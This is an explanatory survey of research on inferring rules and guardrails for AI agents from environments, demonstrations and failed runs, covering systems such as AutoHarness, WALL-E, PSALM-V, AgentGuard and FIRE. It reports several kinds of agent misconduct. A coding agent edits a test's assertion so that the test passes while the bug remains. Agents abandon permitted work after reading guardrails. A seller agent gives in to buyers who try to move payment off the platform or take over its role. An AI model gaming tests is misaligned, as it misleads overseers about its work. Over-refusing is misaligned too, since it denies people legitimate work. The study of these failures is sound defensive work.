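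Hazard analysis can also produce more requirements than anyone can use. When Hong and colleagues ran an automated version for the medical assistant, it generated 5,138 candidate requirements. They took a random 4% and condensed those further. Someone writing rules in practice would choose by importance instead of at random, but would still discard most of the list, possibly including a requirement that covers a failure that later occurs.

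A broad ban can cover failures that nobody has listed. Doshi and colleagues mention a rule that forbids the calendar agent from sending any email after it has read the calendar. The rule would stop every leak of calendar details by email. It would also stop the agent from emailing colleagues about a moved meeting, which is part of its job.

### Policies too vague to encode

A policy written for human employees may leave open questions that have to be settled in code. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) read the clauses of τ²-Bench's policies before looking at any runs and found 17 such gaps, 15 for the airline and two for the shop. One airline clause forbids changes to basic economy flights, while another lets every customer change cabin. The policy does not specify whether a customer may upgrade from basic economy and then change the flight. In the shop, the agent may modify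 an order only once, but it is unclear whether a failed attempt counts.

A person or a model can decide such cases one at a time, but a coded rule applies the same interpretation to every customer. The benchmark's maintainers have not settled the upgrade question either. In the later version, τ³-bench, one task allows the upgrade route and another does not, though both depend on the same clause.

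Cao proposes correcting the policy, since one added sentence would settle the question for all future cases. Before writing any code, authors can look for gaps by asking whether a clause covers the situation, handles borderline cases and combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on something unstated.

Sharma goes further and treats ambiguity in an agent's instructions as a defect. When ContextCov reads a rule too strictly and blocks a valid action, the agent can propose a clearer instruction. In a software project, such a block may delay work by a few minutes. But an airline that took this approach would refuse changes to customers who might be entitled to them until someone rewrote the ambiguous clause.

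A simpler process sometimes makes the ambiguity harmless. In the shop, a modified order changes status, and the tools then reject any further modification. The two gaps in the shop's policy affected no tasks, while the airline's gaps affected seven of 50. The airline has a more complicated policy and more permissive tools, so this comparison can't show which matters more.

An author who is unsure about a reading can also test the rule before enforcing it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends running new rules in a mode that records what they would have done without stopping any action. For an upgrade rule, the log would list the bookings that the rule would have blocked, and the airline could decide those cases before the rule affected any customers.

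## Rules inferred from an environment that rejects illegal actions

An airline's booking tool may accept a cancellation that breaks the airline's policy, so someone has to write that rule by hand. A chess server, by contrast, rejects illegal moves itself, and each rejection labels a move as invalid in a particular position. If an agent can practise in an environment that rejects illegal actions, a program can collect these labels and infer the preconditions for a valid action.

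Copying rules that the environment already enforces makes sense when a refusal has serious consequences. In a chess competition between language models on Kaggle, illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. A checker that encodes the rules can catch such a move before it reaches the server and let the model try again. The benefit is smaller when a refusal uses up only one turn, as when a shop returns the message "please select a size".

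### AutoHarness

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-2.5-Flash write its own move checkers for 145 text games, including chess, Sudoku and Blackjack. Some of these games normally list the available moves, so the researchers removed the lists to keep the checkers from copying them.

For each game, the model writes two Python functions. `is_legal_action` takes the board and a move, both as text, and returns true or false. `propose_action` takes the board and returns a move that should be legal. In a real match, the main version of the system has Gemini propose each move and checks it with `is_legal_action`. If the function returns false, the harness asks Gemini again, with a warning that the last move was illegal.

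The first attempt at this code usually contains mistakes, so a search program improves it. The program keeps every version in a tree, in which each branch is a revision of an earlier version. A round of the search goes as follows:

1. The program picks a version to revise.
2. That version plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps. Play stops if the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
3. A component called the critic receives up to five of the failed steps and combines their errors.
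4. The refiner, which is Gemini-2.5-Flash again, reads the code and the errors and writes a new version, which joins the tree.

The search ends when all the practice moves are legal or time runs out.

The search has to choose which version to revise. A version with 90% legal moves looks better than one with 60%, but its basic approach may leave little room for improvement. The search uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options of uncertain value. It keeps a probability distribution over how promising each version is, based here on the version's share of legal moves. It then draws one random number from each distribution and revises the version with the highest number. It usually picks the 90% version but sometimes picks the 60% version, more often when the estimates are very uncertain.

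What the refiner changes depends on both the checker's answer and the game's:

| `is_legal_action` | The game | Functions to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the move | Rejects it | Both |
| Rejects the move | Rejects it | `propose_action` only |
| Accepts the move | Accepts it | None |
| Rejects the move | Accepts it | Not specified |

In the first row, the checker missed an invalid action. In the second, the checker was right and only the proposal was bad. The last row is a false block, for which Lou and colleagues describe no revision.

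### Results in the games

The search took an average of 14.5 rounds for the 32 games that the researchers later used in matches, and 19 of those games took fewer than ten rounds. Chess took 64 and Othello 62. In new test runs of 1,000 steps, with ten random seeds per game, every move the finished code played was legal in all 145 games.

In matches, the checker helped the small model compete with a larger one:

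| | Gemini-2.5-Flash with checker | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 16 two-player games: share of matches won | 56.3% | 38.2% |
| 16 one-player games: average reward | 0.745 | 0.707 |

Flash with the checker came out ahead in 9 of the two-player games. In the one-player games, it scored higher in 8 and tied in 5. Flash alone averaged 0.673 in the one-player games, so the checker added about 0.07.

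Even with the checker, Flash still made illegal moves in 7 of the 16 one-player games. Its share of legal moves rose from 68% to 98% in Peg Jump, a peg solitaire game, and from 85% to 97% in the Fifteen Puzzle. The practice moves came from the program's own `propose_action`. If the test runs worked the same way, a perfect score there would not show how well the checker handles moves that only the language model would think of. *HarnessCompass* (2026), which presents a later system that searches for better harnesses for coding agents, lists overfitting to the search tasks as a general weakness of such methods.

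These inferred rules rested partly on something close to a specification, as well as on the refusals. The refiner's prompt included the game's name and a description of the game and its moves, and Gemini's training had already covered games like chess. The researchers' published Minesweeper code assumes that a standard board hides ten mines, which a comment describes as "a common setup".

### Would the search notice a checker that is too strict?

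A perfect score doesn't show that the chess checker allows every legal move, because the score only measures how many of the moves played were legal. Suppose the checker rejects castling, a legal move in which the king and a rook move together. If `propose_action` never castles and every practice move is legal, the search still stops with a perfect score. A checker that accepted just one legal move in each position could also score 100%.

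A false block could be detected only if the program played a move that its own checker had rejected and the game accepted it. Even then, the score would count the move as legal and would not prompt further search.

The match results suggest that the checker didn't block many good moves, since that would probably have made Flash play worse. But they can't rule out occasional false blocks, because Flash would usually find another move. The researchers could have tested for false blocks directly using the lists of available moves they removed. In the opening position, for example, the chess server lists 20 valid moves, and any that `is_legal_action` rejects is a false block.

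Including the game's reward in the score would also penalize an overly strict program. Lou and colleagues did this in a variant where the code plays without a language model. A version scored 0 if it made an illegal move and otherwise 0.5 + 0.5*r*, where *r* is the reward between 0 and 1. A program that kept to a few safe but useless moves would score about 0.5, so the search would continue. After 89 rounds on average, the programs made no illegal moves in the 16 one-player games and earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. This method works for puzzles whose whole strategy fits in code, but the program replaces the agent rather than checking its actions.

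### Preconditions from successful demonstrations

Overly strict rules are harder to avoid when the data contain no rejected actions. *Code Models Are Zero-Shot Precondition Reasoners* (Logeswaran, Sohn and colleagues, 2023) infers preconditions from a few recorded runs in which everything went right. A code model reads a run and suggests conditions for each action. A program then discards any condition that was ever false when the demonstrator took that action, and prefers the strictest of those that remain.

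In one test, an assistant helped people find restaurants. The only true precondition for giving a detail, such as a phone number, was that the user had asked for it. In all the demonstrations, a database search had also succeeded beforehand, so the inferred rule required both. The rule never allowed the action when it was invalid, but it covered only 57% of the situations in which the action was valid. OntoGuard took prerequisites from expert runs, and these blocked valid shortcuts for the same reason.

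The rules still helped in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The harness resampled the agent's action until one met the inferred preconditions. If none did, it used the agent's first choice, which limited the damage from rules that were too strict. For an agent using the standard ReAct loop, the share of actions that satisfied the true preconditions rose from 81% to 96%, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 44% to 48%.

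### WALL-E

*WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) learns rules from both accepted and rejected actions. Its agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players mine materials and craft tools. Before the agent acts, a second language model predicts whether the action will succeed. If it predicts failure, the agent gets an explanation and a suggestion and plans again. The second model was trained on a lot of information about such worlds, but some of its predictions are wrong, and the rules are meant to correct them.

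The system learns its rules in five steps, which it repeats after each round of play:

1. A program compares the predictions with what happened and collects the wrong ones.
2. A language model reads the real record and writes new rules in ordinary language, such as "mining fails if the tool does not suit the material".
3. The model revises or drops earlier rules that conflict with the record.
4. The model translates the rules into code.
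5. A program tests the coded rules and prunes them.

Pruning begins by discarding any rule that gives a wrong answer on a recorded action. The program then looks for a small set of rules that corrects as many wrong predictions as possible, known as a maximum-coverage problem. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if the program keeps rule *i*, and *yⱼ* be 1 if at least one kept rule corrects mistake *j*. The program maximises

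Σ *yⱼ* − λ Σ *xᵢ*,

where λ is a very small penalty for each rule kept.

For example, suppose the model wrongly expected success in five cases: mining iron with a wooden pickaxe (1), diamond with a stone one (2), gold with a stone one (3), crafting a pickaxe with no crafting table nearby (4), and crafting a bucket with too little iron (5). Five candidate rules have survived the first test:

| Rule | Mistakes it corrects |
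|---|---|
| A. Mining fails if the pickaxe is too weak for the material | 1, 2, 3 |
| B. Mining diamond with a stone pickaxe fails | 2 |
| C. Crafting a pickaxe fails without a table nearby | 4 |
| D. Crafting fails if materials are missing | 5 |
| E. Mining fails if no block is within reach | None |

The program solves the problem greedily, always adding the rule that corrects the most remaining mistakes. It takes A first, then C and D. It skips B because A already covers mistake 2, and E because the model already predicted those failures correctly. With λ = 0.01, keeping A, C and D gives 5 − 0.03 = 4.97, and adding B would lower this to 4.96.

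Dropping rule E is sensible when the rules only supplement a model. It would be risky if the rules had to prevent an action every time, because a model that has predicted a failure correctly so far may get the next case wrong. The count also weights all mistakes equally, whether they waste a piece of wood or kill the player.

The first test in step 5 gives WALL-E a protection that AutoHarness lacks. If a rule predicts that an action will fail and the record contains a case where the action succeeded, the program deletes the rule. But the record can contain such a case only if the agent has tried the action, and a wrong rule, once in place, steers the agent away from trying it.

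Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on Minecraft tasks that they had kept out of the learning phase:

| Use of the learned rules | Tasks completed | Average rounds of replanning |
|---|---|---|
| No rules and no predictions | 37% | 35 |
| Predictions without rules | 38% | 34 |
| Rules in the agent's prompt, no predictions | 61% | 23 |
| Rules correct the predictions | 69% | 16 |

Having a model check the plan barely helped until that model was given the rules. The rules helped more when they were used to check proposed actions than when they were added to the prompt as advice, though the check also supplied suggestions. In ALFWorld, the system completed 95% of tasks after six rounds of learning, the same as the best earlier method in the comparison.

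### WALL-E 2.0

The successor, *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), supplements the rules with two graphs built by a model. One records what each product requires or consumes, and the other records where the agent has seen things, so a rule can use facts that are no longer in view. Every coded rule now has the form "if these conditions hold, the action succeeds (or fails)", and makes no prediction otherwise. If a rule contradicts the model's prediction, the rule overrides it. The agent can replan only a limited number of times, after which its last proposal goes ahead even if a rule predicts failure, so the outcome can occasionally show that a rule is wrong.

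The main test was Mars, a Minecraft-like game whose designers changed its rules so that common sense misleads. In some versions, cows shoot arrows at the player. Mars tests learning from an environment better than chess does, because a model can't have learned the altered rules in training. The learned knowledge eventually corrected 92% of the model's wrong predictions. Over eight versions of the game, the average reward was 6.7, compared with 5.1 for the original WALL-E and 5.5 for IfR, a method that puts learned rules into the prompt as text.

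In each of the three versions that combined two kinds of change, however, an earlier method earned a higher average reward than WALL-E 2.0. When terrain, survival and crafting rules all changed at once, WALL-E 2.0's reward was only 1.3. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their rule format fits single mechanisms and can't express more complicated ones. Removing the two graphs lowered the average reward by 24%, so rules about individual actions were not enough on their own, even in a game.

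### Refusals without a reason

A refusal shows that some precondition was false, but often not which one. ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens". *RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives an example of an agent misreading this reply. The agent was standing in the middle of a kitchen, too far from the fridge to interact with it. It tried to open the fridge, got "Nothing happens", and concluded that the fridge must already be open. It then tried to take an apple from the fridge, got the same reply, and concluded that there was no apple inside. Six steps later it walked to the fridge and found it closed.

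RPMS stores such failures as lessons, each containing the failed action, the situation and a corrective rule. During practice on 140 tasks, it recorded 157 lessons, 64 successful action sequences and 12 confirmed descriptions of actions. After three failed attempts to take a potato from a countertop, for example, the resulting rule required the agent to be at the location and the container to be open. At least the second condition is irrelevant to that case, because a countertop has no door.

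Later, RPMS retrieves lessons from similar tasks and puts them in the agent's prompt, but it doesn't block any actions. Code tracks where the agent is and what it holds, and filters out lessons from situations that don't match the current one. For example, a lesson learned with an empty hand doesn't appear while the agent is carrying something. RPMS also has a manual of rules written by people, which takes priority over the lessons.

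On 134 new tasks, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model achieved these results:

| Knowledge in the prompt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 35.8% |
| Memories only | 41.0% |
| Written rules only | 50.7% |
| Both, without resolving conflicts | 47.8% |
| Both, with conflicts resolved | 59.7% |

The written rules contributed more than the memories, which sometimes lowered the success rate. On tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp, memories alone cut success from 56% to 11%. On cooling tasks, adding memories to the written rules lowered it from 62% to 48%, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to lessons from failures that conflicted with how cooling works in the simulator. The gain from adding memories to the written rules is also uncertain. The researchers tested its significance only for a weaker version of the system, which completed 53.0% of tasks, and found no significant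 difference from rules alone.

### PSALM-V's changing beliefs

When it is unclear why an action was refused, a system can record a confidence level for each possible precondition. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that work from images. As in STRIPS, the planner needs every action's preconditions and effects. PSALM-V starts without them and learns them by trying out plans.

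When an action changes nothing or restarts the game, a language model first checks whether the system's representation of the scene is wrong, for instance missing an object. If so, the system corrects the representation and leaves the action's preconditions unchanged. Otherwise, the model guesses an error message, such as "the hand was not empty", and proposes preconditions that would explain it.

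Each proposed precondition φ has a belief *p* between 0 and 1. It starts at 1 and then changes every round:

*p*ₙₑᵥᵥ = max(0, 0.8*p* + 0.2*g* − 0.14*c*)

Here *g* is 1 if the model proposes φ again in that round, and *c* is 1 if it proposes the opposite. (The paper prints "min" instead of "max", evidently by mistake, since "min" would keep every belief at or below zero.) Suppose the model once proposed that picking up a block requires an empty hand. If it doesn't mention this in the next round, the belief falls to 0.8. If it then proposes the opposite, the belief falls to 0.64 − 0.14 = 0.5.

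The system uses the belief as a probability, so the planner has a 50% chance of receiving the empty-hand condition in the next round. When the condition is absent, the planner may try the action with a full hand, which produces new evidence. This lets the system disprove a doubtful rule, whereas a fixed rule would have kept the agent from trying. But the beliefs reflect the model's predictions about outcomes, so if the model repeats the same wrong prediction, the belief stays at 1.

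Zhu and colleagues scored the learned preconditions and effects against the true ones using F1, which combines the share of learned conditions that are correct with the share of true conditions learned. In ALFRED, a 3D household simulator, PSALM-V scored 91 out of 100. The score fell to 64 without the guessed error messages and to 65 without the check on the system's picture of the scene. These drops suggest that both kinds of diagnosis matter when actions are rejected without an explanation.

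The planner then completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 37% for Claude 3.7 planning directly. When Claude wrote all the preconditions and effects in one attempt, they scored 76, but the planner completed no tasks with them. A single missing condition can make a planner fail, so a fairly accurate set of rules may be useless for planning.

On a real robot arm that stacked coloured blocks, PSALM-V recovered all the true conditions in three tasks after an average of 9.3 actions, even though the arm sometimes put a block in the wrong place. The researchers had to supply the names of the actions and a vocabulary of possible facts, such as "arm empty". PSALM-V could not learn a precondition outside that vocabulary, however many actions were refused.

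### When the environment accepts a wrong action

All these methods need the environment to react when an action is invalid, and websites often don't. If the shoe-shopping agent doesn't choose a size and the shop puts size 40 in the cart, the page shows an ordinary confirmation. AutoHarness would count the click as legal, RPMS would have no failure to store, and PSALM-V would register the page change as expected. WALL-E could even prune a correct rule, because the confirmation would count as evidence against a rule predicting that the click would fail without a chosen size.

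The form of an action can affect whether an error is silent. *Look Before You Leap* tested this with 640 edits to Python files. When edits specified line numbers and the file had since shifted by one line, 99.1% changed the wrong lines without raising an error. None did when they quoted the exact text to replace, because an edit failed if that text was missing or appeared more than once. A system that learned from line-number edits would record almost every corrupted file as a success.

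Developers can sometimes change a tool so that it rejects an error it would otherwise accept. The shop's order tool, for example, could require the agent to state the size and reject the order if that size didn't match the cart. This check would still miss the error if the agent had misread the customer's size, because the stated size would match the cart.

Refusals can also lead to false rules. A payment page may fail because the server is down, and a system that blames the agent's action would infer a precondition that doesn't exist. This risk is especially high on websites that models generate for training. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of tasks on such sites could be completed before repairs. Three rounds of checking and repair raised this to 90.7%.

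An agent can't place thousands of wrong orders in a real shop to find out which ones it rejects, so it usually needs a practice site. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes copies of websites in which a program checks the final state against the task. In one task, the agent must sort apartments by price and report the first one. Such a check would detect the wrong shoe size that the shop accepted. But it produces only one result for the whole run, so a person or a model still has to review the trace to find the action that caused the failure.

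## Rules derived from failed runs

When a website accepts a wrong action, the first sign of trouble may come after the run has ended. The customer receives shoes in size 40, and the trace contains dozens of steps that all appeared to succeed. Getting a rule out of such a run takes six steps:

1. Locate the faulty action. Here it is the click on "Add to cart", because the later payment would have been fine with the right shoes in the cart.
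2. Describe the context. The product page was open, the size menu was empty, and the customer had asked for size 42.
3. Generalise. A rule about this pair of shoes would rarely apply again, so it becomes "Do not add an item to the cart while one of its options is unset".
4. Merge. If another failed run produced a similar rule about colours, one rule can replace both.
5. Test. The rule should stop the failed run but allow good ones. This rule would fail on a water bottle with an optional engraving, so its author has to limit it to required options.
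6. Deploy. The harness can enforce the rule or give it to the agent as advice.

### Locating the faulty action

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to find the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19. The correct answer was six. The table was complete, but the agent at step 16 had overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so a rule based on step 19 would not have addressed the cause.

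DeFA links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used, then marks steps that may have broken a task requirement. It follows the links to see where each error came from and whether a later step corrected it, and selects one step as the cause.

DeFA found the exact step where the run went wrong in 49–53% of 184 failed runs from the Who&When benchmark, depending on which of three models it used. It found the exact step in 76–80% of 300 text-based runs from a newer version, in which the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors. On the original benchmark, about half of the rules written from these diagnoses would be based on the wrong step and might forbid a harmless action.

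Better diagnoses led to better lessons when Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's results into Trace2Skill, a system that writes instructions for agents from their past runs. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis.

### Testing a candidate rule

A correct diagnosis can still produce a useless rule. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested candidate rules before letting them block anything. The agent in their study sells goods to simulated buyers, some of whom try to move the payment off the platform, take over the agent's role or waste its time. The researchers told the agent to give in to such buyers so that it would produce plenty of failures to learn from.

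After a violation, a model wrote a candidate rule. The system ran three hostile and three ordinary conversations with the rule and without it, and a model judge labelled the seller's replies. To pass, the rule had to stop at least one violation, leave no violations in these runs, and block no additional safe replies. If the rule failed, the model could revise it once.

Only three of the 26 candidate rules passed, all about payments and private data. Violations remained in the tests of 20 candidates, 13 blocked more safe replies, and 12 never stopped a violation. Some failed for several reasons. One rejected rule required the harness to refuse buyers who claimed an executive's approval for special treatment. The rule was sensible in principle but stopped none of the three violations in its test. The standard was also strict, because a narrow rule could fail because of a violation it was never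 meant to prevent.

Shi and colleagues then compared three sets of rules on new buyers:

| Rules in place | Hostile conversations with a violation | Ordinary conversations with a false block |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 57.0% | 0% |
| Fixed rules and all 26 candidates | 28.9% | 13.3% |
| Fixed rules and the three that passed | 31.1% | 0% |

The three tested rules prevented almost as many violations as all 26. Their advantage in false blocks is less certain, because it varied between repetitions and three randomly chosen rules would probably also block less than all 26. The three tested rules also blocked ten safe replies in the hostile conversations.

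In a separate test, a model wrote a rule after an agent had ordered the same stock twice. The rule blocks an order if an earlier order for the same product from the same supplier is still on its way. The agent placed a duplicate order in all 12 risky cases without the rule and in none with it, and all 12 normal orders still went through with the rule in place. But the researchers counted every second order for a product already on its way as a duplicate, so the test couldn't show whether the rule would block orders from a shop that needed more stock.

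### AgentGuard: from 461 traces to 15 guardrails

*AgentGuard* applies the pipeline to coding agents on a larger scale. It starts with 642 recorded failures on 382 tasks from an earlier project, ABTest. Each task is a series of ordinary programming steps with one trap, such as an unsafe request, a command that doesn't exist, or an instruction too ambiguous to follow without asking. ABTest's reviewers had already marked one faulty action in every trace, so AgentGuard did not have to find it.

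The researchers divided the failures by task before deriving any rules. They used 461 traces from 282 tasks to build the rules and kept 100 other tasks for the evaluation. If they had divided the traces at random, the same task could have appeared in both groups, and a rule could have scored well by fitting that task's details.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests. The agent instead edits the failing test's assertion, the line that states the expected result. The test now passes and the bug remains. AgentGuard first records this as a finding with five parts: the context, the action, the outcome, the evidence in the trace, and the stage of work. It then turns the finding into a rule, which also has five fields:

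| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| When | The task requires a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug |
| DoNot | Change the assertion to get past the failure |
| Unless | The task explicitly calls for a correction to the test |
| Instead | Fix the source code and rerun the test |
| ApplyAt | While modifying the project and validating the change |

The "Instead" field matters because an agent that knows only what to avoid may give up.

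AgentGuard reduced the 461 findings from the 461 traces to 15 guardrails. It combines two rules if they forbid the same action at the same stage under compatible conditions and recommend the same alternative. A general rule can replace a specific one only if it keeps the specific rule's exceptions and doesn't restrict additional legitimate work. If rules call for different responses to the same action, AgentGuard keeps them separate or makes their conditions more precise.

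AgentGuard's guardrails cover broad areas of work. For example, one requires the agent to diagnose a failed command before making a single limited correction, and another requires it to preview which files a command will affect. Each rule must be based on evidence in a trace, depend on something the agent can observe before acting, offer a clear alternative, and not interfere with legitimate work. These criteria apply to the rule as written, and AgentGuard has no equivalent of the trial conversations that eliminated 23 of the 26 candidate rules for the seller.

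AgentGuard also only adds the relevant guardrails to the model's context as advice and doesn't intercept actions. A hook could enforce part of the example by blocking edits to test files, but it would have to interpret the user's request reliably to apply the exception.

### AgentGuard's results

The evaluation used Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent attempted each of the 100 tasks three times with the guardrails and three times without them. Three people reviewed all 600 traces.

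| Outcome | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took at least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| The agent handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| The agent finished all the legitimate work that was still possible | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| The agent refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| The agent completed the task | 21.7% | 35.0% |

To complete a task, the agent had to avoid all abnormal actions, handle the trap, and finish the remaining legitimate work. The gain of 13.3 points has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 21.7. The fall in finished legitimate work, from 49% to 42%, could be due to chance.

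In the over-refusals, the agent read a guardrail and gave up on work that it could safely have continued, although nothing blocked it. For instance, it dropped the rest of a task after correctly refusing one unsafe step. The reviewers judged that AgentGuard had prevented an abnormal action in 129 of the 300 runs, but in 29 of those the agent also abandoned some legitimate work. In another 26 runs, it abandoned legitimate work with no gain in safety.

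All 600 runs used the same project, Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, so the results don't show whether the guardrails work as well in other projects. The evaluation tasks contained the same kinds of trap as the tasks used to derive the rules. Every evaluation task had a trap, so 69% is not the rate of abnormal behaviour to expect in normal use. The reviewers agreed closely with one another, but they knew which version they were judging because they could see the guardrails in the traces.

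The comparison was between guardrails and no guardrails, so it doesn't show how much the content of the rules mattered, and any reminder to be careful might have helped.

### FIRE's rules

Agarwal and Jain designed their test of FIRE to answer that question. FIRE deals with agents that solve a problem and then lose the solution. In one case, an agent wrote a server, confirmed that it responded, and ended its turn. The server ran inside the agent's command-line session, so it shut down when the session closed, and the grading program found nothing running.

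A FIRE rule is a tuple

P = (E, G, A, R, S).

- E, the eligibility predicate, reads the task description once and decides whether the rule applies to the task.
- G, the runtime predicate, reads the agent's past actions when the user submits the prompt, before each tool call, and when the agent tries to stop.
- A is the intervention, which either gives the agent an instruction or denies a tool call.
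- R is the release condition. Together with a limit on reminders, it prevents endless loops.
- S is the rule's own record of the run, such as whether the agent has launched a server.

The server rule checks the task description for phrases about a service that must stay reachable (E). It records whether the agent launched the server as an independent process and whether a later command tested it (S). If the agent tries to stop before doing both (G), the rule tells it to do them (A). In the trial, an agent that received this message relaunched its server with one command, tested it with another, and passed.

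Agarwal and Jain derived FIRE's rules by running an agent twice on each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks with automatic grading. They read the traces of failed attempts and looked for cases where the agent was evidently able to solve the task. In many of these cases, its other attempt had succeeded. They set aside failures that came from a lack of ability or had no visible warning sign. They grouped the rest by cause instead of by task and wrote rules that name no particular task. AI tools helped them inspect the traces and write code, but the two researchers decided on the rules themselves.

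The main version, for a mid-priced model called GPT-5.6 Terra, has eight families of rules:

| Family | When the rule intervenes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Service persistence | The agent tries to stop, but its server would close with the session or still needs a test | Instruct it to relaunch the server independently and test it |
| Deployment preservation | A command would delete or reset a deployment that the agent has tested | Deny the command |
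| Database evidence | A command could alter a damaged database that the agent hasn't copied | Deny it until a full copy exists |
| Exact replacement | The agent edits text in which it may make only listed replacements | Instruct it to follow the list and compare the versions mechanically |
| LaTeX log | The agent tries to stop after building a document that must have no overlong lines | Instruct it to search the final log for the warning |
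| Binary equivalence | The agent runs its rewrite of a program, or tries to stop, without comparing it with the original | Instruct it to compare outputs and size |
| Token accounting | The agent tries to stop after counting the tokens in a dataset | Instruct it to check the subtotals against the total |
| Enumeration | The agent tries to stop on a task that asks for every valid answer | Instruct it to list and test all candidates |

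Only two families of rules block actions. The database rule is an ordinary precondition that keeps denying the command until the condition holds. Opening a damaged database can overwrite the data the agent is supposed to recover, so a reminder afterwards would come too late.

The researchers went through 13 versions before settling on these rules. They dropped broad rules that told the agent to verify more thoroughly, avoid repetition, stay within the task's scope, or attend to words such as "all". These rules either had no effect or tended to intervene in runs that then failed. Narrower rules also needed repairs. The phrase "one per line" in a chess task wrongly activated the checks for exact replacement. An early server rule treated any Python script as a server and intervened in 82 of 178 attempts. The database rule at first missed databases that the agent opened through Python. For some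 failures, including illegal chess moves, the researchers wrote no rule because they found no point where the harness could reliably intervene.

### A trial with a sham

An agent that receives any message as it tries to stop may look over its work again and fix a mistake, whatever the message says. To separate this effect from the effect of the rules' content, Agarwal and Jain compared five conditions:

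- no intervention
- FIRE's rules
- a sham, which interrupted the agent at the same events as the rules but only gave it general advice to review its work
- a standing instruction to verify the result before stopping
- a general request to reconsider the solution

The agent attempted 30 tasks twice under each condition, for a total of 300 attempts. FIRE's rules applied to 14 of the tasks. The researchers fixed the rules, the tasks and the analysis in advance and ran the conditions in random order. On the 14 tasks, the results were:

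| Condition | Attempts with an intervention | Attempts with the corrected behaviour | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | None | 11 of 24 | 11 of 28 |
| FIRE's rules | 25 of 28 | 22 of 24 | 17 of 28 |
| Sham | 26 of 28 | 13 of 24 | 10 of 28 |
| Always verify | 28 of 28 | 14 of 24 | 11 of 28 |
| Reconsider | 28 of 28 | 12 of 24 | 12 of 28 |

The corrected behaviour is what each rule requires, such as copying the database before opening it. A program checked the agent's commands for this behaviour, but could not check four attempts in each condition.

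In the main comparison, success was 25.0 percentage points higher with the rules than with the sham (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 46.4, p = 0.061). The interval excludes zero, but the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two are calculated by different methods, which can disagree when there are only 14 tasks. Success was also 21.4 points higher with the rules than with no intervention (p = 0.032). The rules probably help, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

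The evidence that the rules' content changed what agents did is stronger. The risky situation arose about equally often in every condition, and the sham interrupted as many attempts as the rules did. Yet the corrected behaviour was barely more common with the sham than with no intervention. On the 16 tasks outside the rules' scope, the rules never triggered, and agents succeeded in 21 of 32 attempts with the rules and 20 of 32 without them.

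The sham matches the two families of blocking rules less closely. It gave general advice where those rules would have denied a command, because repeated denials without a useful reason could have left the agent stuck. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of these rules' messages from the effect of the block.

The 14 tasks also came from the set the researchers had used to develop the rules, so the trial can show that the rules work on these tasks, but not that they would prevent similar failures on tasks the researchers had never seen.

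### Why corrected attempts still failed

FIRE's rules produced the corrected behaviour in 22 attempts, but 10 of those attempts still failed. The rules correct the agent's procedure, which does not guarantee a correct solution.

The clearest cases are the two attempts to rewrite a program so that its output matched the original's. In both, the agent compared the outputs as instructed. The comparison could show that the rewrite was wrong, but the agent still couldn't figure out how the original worked.

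Five more failures came from the server rule, where the agent relaunched and tested its server in all 12 attempts but passed only seven. A server can stay reachable and still do the wrong thing. In the remaining failures in a separate test of this rule with a more expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the server responded but the script for publishing new files was faulty.

The agent succeeded in all four attempts with the database rule, the best record of any rule, but it also succeeded in three of four without it. The copy removed the main danger, and the agent could already do the rest.

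### The full suite and the cost of broad rules

Agarwal and Jain also ran three versions of GPT-5.6 on 87 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, twice with rules and twice without. Each model had its own set of rules.

| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks solved both times | Tasks with an intervention | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 59.8% → 63.2% | 50.6% → 54.0% | 12 | −5.2% |
| Terra | 64.4% → 70.7% | 55.2% → 60.9% | 15 | +0.9% |
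| Sol | 75.3% → 80.5% | 64.4% → 73.6% | 81 | +47.7% |

All three models improved, but none of the gains in successful attempts was statistically significant. Much of the change in results was due to chance. With Terra, results improved on 21 tasks and worsened on 11, but the rules intervened on only 15 tasks, so at least 17 of the 32 changes must have had another cause. Still, 10 of Terra's 11 additional successes came on the 14 tasks that its rules covered, which fits the result of the controlled trial.

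Sol's rules were older and broader, and they intervened on almost every task when the agent tried to stop. They raised the total cost from $111 to $165 and added nine successful attempts, at about $6 each. Without rules, a successful attempt with Sol had cost about 85 cents. Terra's narrower rules added 11 successful attempts for less than 50 cents in total.

On the 14 covered tasks, Terra with rules succeeded in 71.4% of attempts and cost about half as much as Sol without rules, which succeeded in 64.3%. The difference in success rate could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had written Terra's rules for failures on these tasks.

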